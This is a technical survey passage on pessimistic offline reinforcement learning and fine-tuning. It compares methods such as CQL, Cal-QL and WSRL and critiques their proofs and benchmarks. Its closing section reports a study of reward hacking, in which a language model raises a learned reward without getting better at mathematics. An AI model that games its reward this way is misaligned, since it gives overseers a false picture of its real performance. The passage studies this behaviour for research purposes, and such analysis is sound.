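Many researchers concluded that CQL is more pessimistic than it needs to be. In *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022) observed that an unfamiliar action's value only has to be below that of the best recorded action. Suppose two recorded actions are worth 6 and 10, and the network outputs 14 for a third that isn't in the data. Their method, MCQ, trains the third value towards just under 10. The agent then prefers the action worth 10, and the network doesn't have to fit a very low value that could also lower the values of similar actions.

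In a table, this gives a policy at least as good as the behaviour policy. With neural networks and continuous actions, MCQ can't check whether an action is in the data. It therefore trains a generative model to imitate the behaviour policy, draws ten actions from the model and uses the highest of their values as a target y. It minimizes

w · (Bellman error)² + (1 − w) · (Q(s, a) − y)²

where a comes from the current policy, whether or not the data contain it. The weight w replaces α, and a lower w means more pessimism.

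Lyu and colleagues state that no erroneous overestimation will occur, but their proof needs a very accurate generative model. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the largest possible value is 100. If the model's action probabilities differ from the behaviour policy's by 0.01 in total variation, the bound still allows the target to be too high by about 18. At a difference of 0.05, it allows an overestimate of 65.

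On 15 D4RL datasets for walking and running robots, MCQ averaged 79.2 and CQL 67.3. MCQ's relative improvement over CQL was largest on data from random policies. On hopper-random, MCQ scored 31.8 and CQL 7.9, but a Hopper that only stands still scores about 31.

*Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (Shimizu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) penalizes an unfamiliar action only if it is far from the recorded ones. Neural networks usually predict well between known examples and poorly beyond them, so values close to the data may need no correction. The method, SCQ, passes each proposed action through a generative model trained on the dataset and measures how much the model changes it. A large change suggests that the action is unlike anything recorded. SCQ lowers the action's value if the change is greater than the average change for recorded actions. Some recorded actions also count as unfamiliar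 by this test, because some of their changes must exceed the average unless all are equal.

Shimizu and colleagues prove that, for any α in CQL, some α in SCQ gives a value estimate that is still a lower bound but at least as high as CQL's. The proof applies to linear decision processes and assumes that errors close to the data are small. It doesn't provide a way to find the right α.

SCQ averaged 80.3 on the robot datasets, compared with 70.4 for CQL and 70.0 for MCQ. Shimizu and colleagues could not reproduce MCQ's published scores, even with its official code. MCQ averaged nine points less in the new runs than in the published results, a drop equal to most of its original twelve-point lead over CQL.

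In AntMaze, SCQ averaged 79.2 and CQL 50.6, but SCQ's milder penalty explains only a small part of this difference. SCQ also adds an imitation term to the actor for these mazes. In the four medium and large mazes, SCQ averaged 71.9 with its penalty on values and 64.8 without it (α = 0), while CQL's scores, again those published in 2020, average 36.4. So about four fifths of SCQ's lead in those mazes remained without the penalty. The penalty mattered far more on halfcheetah-medium-expert, where removing it cut SCQ's score from 98.8 to 13.4.

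### Using several recorded steps

Kim and Oh's CPQL keeps CQL's penalty but changes the backup. An ordinary backup adds one recorded reward to a value estimate, which the penalty may have made too low. CPQL also uses longer backups, which add up two or more recorded rewards before adding an estimate. It averages all these backups with weights (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of recorded rewards. With λ = 0.7, the first three weights are 0.3, 0.21 and 0.147.

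The recorded rewards came from the behaviour policy's actions, so the backup no longer gives the value of the learned policy π alone. It settles on the value of a mixture that follows π_β with probability λ at each step and π otherwise. This mixture is closer to the data, which shrinks the underestimate. In a table without sampling error, the penalty lowers the mixture's value at each step by

α · (1 − λ) · χ²

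where χ² is the divergence between π and π_β, as in CQL's bounds. CQL lowers the value of π by α · χ². With λ = 0.7, CPQL's underestimate per step is therefore 30% as large. A change in α also has 30% of the effect, which may explain why Kim and Oh found CPQL robust over a wide range of α when CQL is highly sensitive to it. Learning is faster too. For γ = 0.99, repeated backups halve the remaining error in about 21 rounds instead of 69.

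The drawback is a new source of pessimism. Suppose a first step leads to a reward of 10 if the agent then acts well, but only 2 if it then follows the behaviour policy. With one later decision and λ = 0.7, the step's value under the mixture is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4. Srinivasan and colleagues described the same problem in safety critics that learn from reckless behaviour. CPQL should therefore help most when the recorded policy is reasonably good. Its theoretical guarantee of doing at least as well as the behaviour policy applies to the mixture, not to π alone.

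### Adjusting caution to each state

MCQ, SCQ and CPQL each have a caution setting that stays the same in every state. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) instead varies the caution with the amount of evidence. It builds on IQL, in which the expectile τ sets how much weight the better recorded outcomes get. If half the recorded outcomes are worth 0 and half are worth 10, IQL's estimate is 10τ, which is 5 when τ = 0.5 and 9 when τ = 0.9.

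UNIQ trains several value estimates and uses conformal prediction to turn them into a range of uncertainty. Conformal prediction measures prediction errors on held-out data and chooses a range wide enough to contain a given share of those errors. UNIQ then applies less pessimism where the range is narrow and more where it is wide.

This addresses the problem that Singh and colleagues found in their maze, where no single α suited both the narrow hallways and the wide rooms. But the guarantee from conformal prediction applies only to new data that resemble the held-out data. It doesn't cover states that the learned policy reaches but the recorded policy never did, which is where reliable warnings matter most for an offline agent.

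UNIQ beat IQL on the Walker2d tasks and on data with many replayed episodes, using about 250 megabytes of graphics memory, a tenth of what EDAC needs. Upadhyay also reports cases where UNIQ did worse, and presents it as an efficient compromise rather than the best method overall. The experiments tested adaptive caution in IQL, so they don't show how much an adaptive α would help CQL.

### The shape of the penalty

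Buckman and colleagues point out that subtracting the same amount from every policy's value doesn't change how the policies rank. A penalty affects the agent's choices only if it differs between actions or states. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) go further in *Generalization in offline RL*, arguing that when an agent has to act in new situations, the structure of the pessimism matters more than the amount.

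The tasks in this study have a symmetry. In the example, a two-jointed robot arm must reach the centre of a circle from a shoulder fixed somewhere on its edge. The agent trains with the shoulder in four positions, 90 degrees apart, and must then reach the centre from any position on the edge. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change the best joint movements, so a good value function should give the same values after a rotation.

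They prove that a very wide neural network can generalize perfectly from extremely pessimistic values if the values respect the symmetry and the best action's value stays far enough above the others. They also prove that, in some tasks, the network generalizes worse from mildly pessimistic values that break the symmetry. To test this, they trained ordinary networks on values with a known amount of pessimism, measured by the largest underestimate. The scores are averages over 50 seeds, and 1 is essentially perfect.

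| Largest underestimate | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, new positions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric, training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Asymmetric, new positions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The fairest comparison is at an underestimate of 1, where both networks were perfect in training, but the symmetric network scored 0.99 in new positions and the asymmetric one scored 0.68. At an underestimate of 10, the asymmetric network had already failed in training, so its score of 0.23 isn't due to poor generalization alone. With symmetric values, more pessimism raised the score from 0.76 to 0.99, probably because it widened the gap between the best action and the rest.

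The theorems assume that the pessimistic values already pick the best action in every training situation. This assumption excludes the main harm that pessimism does in offline learning. If B is really worth 0.7 in the two-action example, a penalty that makes the agent choose A violates the assumption, and symmetry can't correct the choice. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore show that strong pessimism need not prevent an agent from transferring a good policy to new situations, but not that it is harmless while the agent is learning which policy is good.

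In real offline learning, the data determine the shape of the penalty. If all the records come from one shoulder position, the values will be well supported there and unreliable elsewhere. Weltevrede and colleagues tested two ways to restore the symmetry with IQL. One added rotated copies of the data to the policy's training data. The other penalized the policy for responding differently to a scene and its rotated copy.

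| Data from one position | No correction | Rotated copies | Consistency term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Results with CQL were similar. The consistency term produced these large gains while leaving the values as pessimistic as before. However, the evidence comes from a single simulated task with an exact symmetry that the designers knew in advance, and few practical problems have such a symmetry.

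### Choosing α without trials

In the two-action example, the agent picks B if α is below 0.5 and A if it is above. Only further trials of B could show which choice is right, and offline learning doesn't allow them. Choosing α in larger problems is difficult for the same reason. Its value matters most for actions with few records, where the data provide the least evidence for choosing it.

If a designer trains several policies with different values of α and keeps the one with the highest predicted return, the choice favours the smallest α, because a larger α lowers the predictions. In the example, the predicted reward is 0.7 with α = 0 and 0.4 with α = 1, whatever B's true value. Choosing the highest prediction therefore brings back the selection error that pessimism was meant to remove.

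Researchers usually avoid the problem by running the policies in a simulator to choose a setting. Buckman and colleagues object that this gives the agent information that the offline setting forbids. Published scores for milder methods depend heavily on tuning. Lyu and colleagues tuned MCQ's w for each task. Values from 0.7 to just under 1 usually worked, but 0.5 or 0.3 made the value estimates collapse. Shimizu and colleagues list the need for extensive tuning as a limitation of SCQ, and Kim and Oh chose CPQL's settings separately for each dataset. These scores show what milder pessimism can achieve with well-chosen settings, so a designer who has to guess them should expect lower scores.

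α could also shrink as the dataset grows. Buckman and colleagues argue that justifying such a schedule requires a measure of uncertainty, which the designer could use directly as the penalty. The designer would then choose a confidence level instead of an arbitrary weight. For k actions and a failure probability δ, Xiao and colleagues use α = √(2 log(k/δ)), which is about 2.7 for two actions and δ = 0.05. With that α, the agent would need 34 records of B, still averaging 0.7, before choosing it, instead of 12 with α = 1. A confidence level is easier to interpret than α, but choosing one still requires deciding how much a missed opportunity matters compared with a bad choice.

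Such a formula works for a table of independent records. Neural networks have no equally reliable measure of uncertainty, so in practice setting α still involves some guessing about actions that haven't been tried enough. In the two-action example, eight more trials of B would change the pessimistic agent's choice if the average stayed at 0.7. This is why even a little live practice after offline training can help more than a better penalty.

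## From offline training to live practice

Live practice gives an agent the evidence that its dataset lacked, but an agent trained with CQL often gets worse when the practice begins. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, traced this setback, which they call unlearning, to the same low values that protect the agent while it learns offline. The agent usually recovers, but it wastes trials on the way, and on a real robot the bad actions can do damage. (SOOPER limits such damage by keeping its offline policy ready to take over.)

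### How low values mislead an agent that can explore

Suppose actions A and B are truly worth 10 and 5, but an agent's Q-function rates them at 2 and 1, respectively. Offline, the agent still picks A and would earn 10, so the low ratings do no harm.

Once practice begins, the agent tries B while exploring and earns 5, and training raises B's rating towards 5. A is still rated 2, so the agent switches to B and its reward halves. It recovers only when it happens to try A again and discovers A is worth 10. Any action worth more than 2 could displace A in this way.

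Small errors at each step can produce ratings this low. With γ = 0.99, an underestimate of 0.08 per step adds up to 8, which lowers a value of 10 to 2.

Nakamoto and colleagues saw this pattern in a simulated task where a robot arm used camera images to pick up an object and put it in a container. CQL, IQL, TD3+BC and AWAC (another form of weighted imitation) all scored about 0.5 after offline training. CQL's performance then dropped, and its average Q-value rose sharply. Its success rate recovered while its values were reaching the true range. The other methods improved slowly, and CQL eventually overtook IQL, finishing with a success rate of 97% compared with IQL's 81%.

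### A floor under the estimates

Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) keeps CQL's penalty but stops it from pushing a value below that of a reference policy. It minimizes

α · ( E_{a∼π}[max(Q(s, a), V_ref(s))] − E_{a∼π_β}[Q(s, a)] ) + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − backup)²]

V_ref(s) is the value of the reference policy, for which Nakamoto and colleagues use the behaviour policy. While Q(s, a) is above V_ref(s), the penalty pushes it down as in CQL. Below V_ref(s), the maximum equals V_ref(s), which doesn't depend on Q, so the penalty no longer lowers Q. The program can usually compute V_ref(s) without bootstrapping, by adding up the rewards that followed s in the recorded episode. The published code applies this floor only to actions drawn from the policy, not to the uniformly random actions that CQL also penalizes.

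If the behaviour policy is worth 6 in the example, the penalty stops lowering A's rating once it reaches 6. The agent can then try B, learn that it is worth 5 and stay with A. If the behaviour policy is worth only 3, A's rating can fall to 3 and the agent will switch to B as before. The floor therefore protects the agent only from switching to actions that are worse than the reference policy.

Nakamoto and colleagues split the reward lost in each round of practice, compared with the best policy, into two parts:

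loss = (best value − highest estimate) + (highest estimate − value of the agent's policy)

Before practice, the loss in the example is (10 − 2) + (2 − 10) = 0. After the switch to B, it is (10 − 5) + (5 − 5) = 5. Pessimism keeps the second part small but can make the first part large. The floor limits the first part to 10 − 6 = 4. An idealized version of Cal-QL also has a proven bound on its total loss, which is tighter than an earlier bound for learning without calibration if the reference policy is close to the best policy.

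The main tests covered 11 tasks, with six random seeds. These are some of the scores before and after practice, out of 100:

| Task | CQL | IQL | Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium-diverse | 65 → 98 | 70 → 92 | 75 → 98 |
| AntMaze, large-diverse | 25 → 87 | 40 → 59 | 33 → 95 |
| Kitchen, mixed data | 56 → 50 | 48 → 48 | 38 → 80 |
| Hand turning a pen | 55 → 13 | 88 → 92 | 79 → 99 |
| Hand moving a ball | 6 → 69 | 6 → 45 | 3 → 98 |
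| Average of all 11 | 42 → 71 | 50 → 69 | 44 → 90 |

Cal-QL was no better than IQL before live practice, so its advantage came from improving more during practice. It also lost less reward while practising, with an average regret of 0.22, compared with 0.41 for CQL and 0.38 for IQL, on a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 is the worst result.

Nakamoto and colleagues trained agents with CQL, then removed its penalty when practice began by switching to soft actor-critic, still using both old and new data. The average score fell from 42 to 29, and the score on one kitchen task fell from 71 to 0.

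The benefit of the floor depended on the data. With varied data from a medium-sized maze, CQL's values were already above the floor almost everywhere, and the two methods performed alike. Nakamoto and colleagues then recorded new data in which a scripted controller always walked from the same start to the same goal. CQL's values were much lower on this narrow dataset. Its performance fell at the start of practice and never recovered, while Cal-QL's improved without a drop.

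On 15 datasets for walking and running robots, calibration gave no advantage. CQL's score rose from 66 to 96 and Cal-QL's from 60 to 90, and CQL also had slightly lower regret. A designer with broad data may therefore gain little from the floor.

### Practising without the old data

Cal-QL continues to train on the old dataset during practice, often taking half of each batch from it. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested training the agent only on its new experience. On a kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and IQL fell to nearly zero and did not recover. Cal-QL's success rate also fell, then returned to its earlier level but hardly improved on it.

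They varied the share of old data in each batch between 0 and 25%. With less old data, the Q-function fitted the new experience well but forgot more of what it had learned offline, so its errors on the old dataset grew and its values there diverged.

Low values for unfamiliar actions can start what Zhou and colleagues call a downward spiral. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the Q-function correctly values the action at 9, but it values the policy's next action at only 2. The backup is then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so training lowers a correct value, and later backups carry the error to earlier states. If the agent keeps using CQL's penalty, the values of untried actions fall further.

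This can't be the whole explanation, because IQL has no penalty on unfamiliar actions and it collapsed too. Zhou and colleagues attribute the problem more generally to the sudden change from the old data to a small amount of new experience.

Their remedy, WSRL (warm-start reinforcement learning), first runs the offline policy unchanged for 5,000 steps. The agent then learns from this experience and further practice with soft actor-critic, using ten Q-networks and four updates per step but no pessimistic penalty. Its performance still drops at first but recovers quickly. WSRL beat the other methods that discarded the old data, and it usually learned faster or reached a higher final score than Cal-QL did with the old data.

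Without the 5,000 warm-up steps, WSRL did worse or varied much more between runs, and filling the buffer with 5,000 old records instead didn't work as well. Continuing with Cal-QL after the warm-up was much slower than switching to soft actor-critic. Pessimism was useful before practice, but it held the agent back afterwards if the transition was gentle enough.

Zhou and colleagues also tested WSRL on a real robot arm that had to fit a block with pegs into a frame. After offline training with Cal-QL, the arm succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning, it succeeded in all 20. A method that used the offline data but started with an untrained policy failed all 20 trials after 50 minutes. These results come from a single task.

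But discarding the dataset isn't always best. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared the average return in the data with the return of the offline policy, and predicted that practice should preserve whichever was better. If the policy was better, the agent should start with a warm-up or keep the offline method's penalty. If the data were better, it should continue training on them.

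They tested this in 63 combinations of task, dataset and offline method, with ten seeds each. The prediction was right in 45 cases, and the opposite happened in only 3. In the remaining 15, the result was closer than predicted or one approach won where a tie was predicted. When the offline policy was better than the data, a warm-up beat continued regularization in 27 of 32 cases. Regularization won only when the policy was already close to the best possible.

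In 13 of the 23 cases where the data were better than the policy, agents did better when they kept the data but restarted from an untrained network than when they continued from the offline network. WSRL's success therefore depends on having an offline policy that is a better starting point than an untrained network.

### Other causes of the early drop

Low values are only one reason practice can start badly. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) generated increasingly large datasets in two environments, using a policy that succeeded 70% of the time. Even when there was enough data to learn the best policy offline, performance dropped early in practice.

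De Lara and Shkurti suggest that offline training finds a good set of network weights that is separated from the best online solutions by worse ones. To test this, they moved in a straight line from the weights before practice to those after it and measured the reward along the way. In a kitchen task and a door-opening task, the reward dipped along the line for every earlier method they tried, and it had also dropped during practice for all of them. In Hopper, three of four methods showed no dip along the line, and the same three showed no drop during practice. Training doesn't follow a straight line, as they acknowledge, so this is only indirect evidence.

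SMAC (score-matched actor-critic) changes how the Q-values vary between actions, as well as how high they are. It trains the slope of the Q-function to match the slope of the log-probability of recorded actions, with more emphasis on those from successful episodes. The Q-values then decrease gradually as actions get further from those in the data. On all six tasks, SMAC moved to online learning without a drop in performance, and on four of them its regret was 34 to 58% lower than that of the best rival. Kim and Oh also report no initial drop when practice starts from CPQL's less pessimistic values.

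A more drastic option is to discard the offline Q-function. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, used the offline phase only to imitate the data, then briefly trained a new Q-function before practice began. This generally matched or beat reusing an offline Q-function on simulated manipulation tasks. On one puzzle, it raised one algorithm's success rate from below 40% to about 70%. None of the algorithms tested uses CQL's penalty. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the offline Q-function's values were low because most of the recorded episodes were poor, and the backups carried those poor results into the estimates.

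Zhou and colleagues found that keeping the offline Q-function sped up learning in AntMaze, where the data are broad, but helped little in some other tasks. So it may be worth keeping only if the data were good enough to make it accurate.

In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found that if the imitation used in offline training continues without the old data, the policy model learns to copy the agent's own recent actions. It forgets other useful actions, so the agent tries fewer of them and has less chance to learn their value.

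Islam and colleagues stopped the imitation as soon as practice began but kept training the Q-function. In a task with two cubes, the final success rate was 85%, compared with 40% when imitation continued. In a task where a four-legged robot plays football, the rates were 71% and 19%. Reducing the imitation term to a tenth of its usual strength did not prevent the collapse. Stopping the imitation worked only with a policy model that could represent several good actions in the same state, and failed with a simpler one.

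The best starting policy also depends on whether the live task is the same as the one in the data. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained with different balances between predicted reward and uncertainty. In practice, the most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, but the most optimistic one did best when the researchers changed the rewards and the way the environment responded. They found the same reversal in four other settings. Their method, HiP3, keeps several of these policies and learns during practice which one to use in each state, so the designer doesn't have to choose one level of pessimism in advance.

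### When the live reward is also an estimate

In all these experiments, practice gives the agent the true reward, so it can eventually correct a wrong estimate. Language models often practise with a learned reward instead, which comes from another model trained on examples of human or AI preferences. More practice may then lead to reward hacking, where the language model earns a higher learned reward without getting better at the task.

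Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that more conservative offline training made this worse. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers, one of which is preferred, and minimizes

−log σ( β · [ log π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred) − log π(other)/π_ref(other) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and π_ref is the model before this training. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to π_ref. Sahoo and colleagues used β values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379.

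Each of the three models then practised on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward was the average score from three smaller models trained on preference data. Sahoo and colleagues also measured how often each model's final answers were correct, but did not use this accuracy in training. They divided the reward and the accuracy each by its starting level, then subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. They call the difference the Goodhart gap, after the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. To measure total damage, they added up the gap over time, counting only the periods when it was positive.

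| β | Total damage | Disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β reduces the policy's entropy, so its answers become less varied. In their account, the reward models' scores then diverge more on this narrow set of answers, and the policy exploits the models' errors faster during live practice.

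The first link is weak. Entropy was almost the same in all three models, between about 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative model gained a little entropy during practice. The theory offered for this link also contradicts it. DPO's ideal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), where r is the reward implied by the preferences. If π_ref gives two answers equal probability and one has a reward 1 higher, the ideal policy chooses the better answer 96% of the time at β = 0.310 and 60% at β = 2.379, so its entropy rises with β. The derivation in the appendix also shows entropy rising with β, although the proposition it is meant to prove states the opposite.

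The conservative model's answers were slightly closer to the reward models' training data, as the usual argument for conservatism predicts. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this in their results, but in their conclusion they still describe the answers as outside that data.

The damage measure also has problems. The gap was negative most of the time, meaning accuracy was higher relative to its starting level than the learned reward was. For the least conservative model, the gap reached −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero could explain this, because the formula would then divide by a tiny constant. A later accuracy of about 36% would produce a gap of that size. In that case, the model had improved a great deal at mathematics, but the total doesn't count this improvement because it leaves out negative gaps.

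The three models also practised under different conditions, because a penalty with strength proportional to β kept each one close to its offline version. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of conservative offline training from that of a stronger constraint during practice.

Three results are also too few to establish a trend. If β had no effect, the three damage scores would still rise in order one time in six, so the reported significance level below 0.05 isn't justified. Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs. They base their recommendation to keep β below about 1.08 on a curve with three adjustable parameters fitted to three points. They acknowledge that such a curve fits exactly by construction, and that other models and tasks need testing.

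Even if the result holds up, it may not apply to CQL. DPO's β limits how far the policy moves from a reference model, much like the imitation term in TD3+BC, but it doesn't lower the estimated values of unfamiliar actions as CQL does. Those low values cause the unlearning that Nakamoto and colleagues found, which happens even when the live reward is correct.
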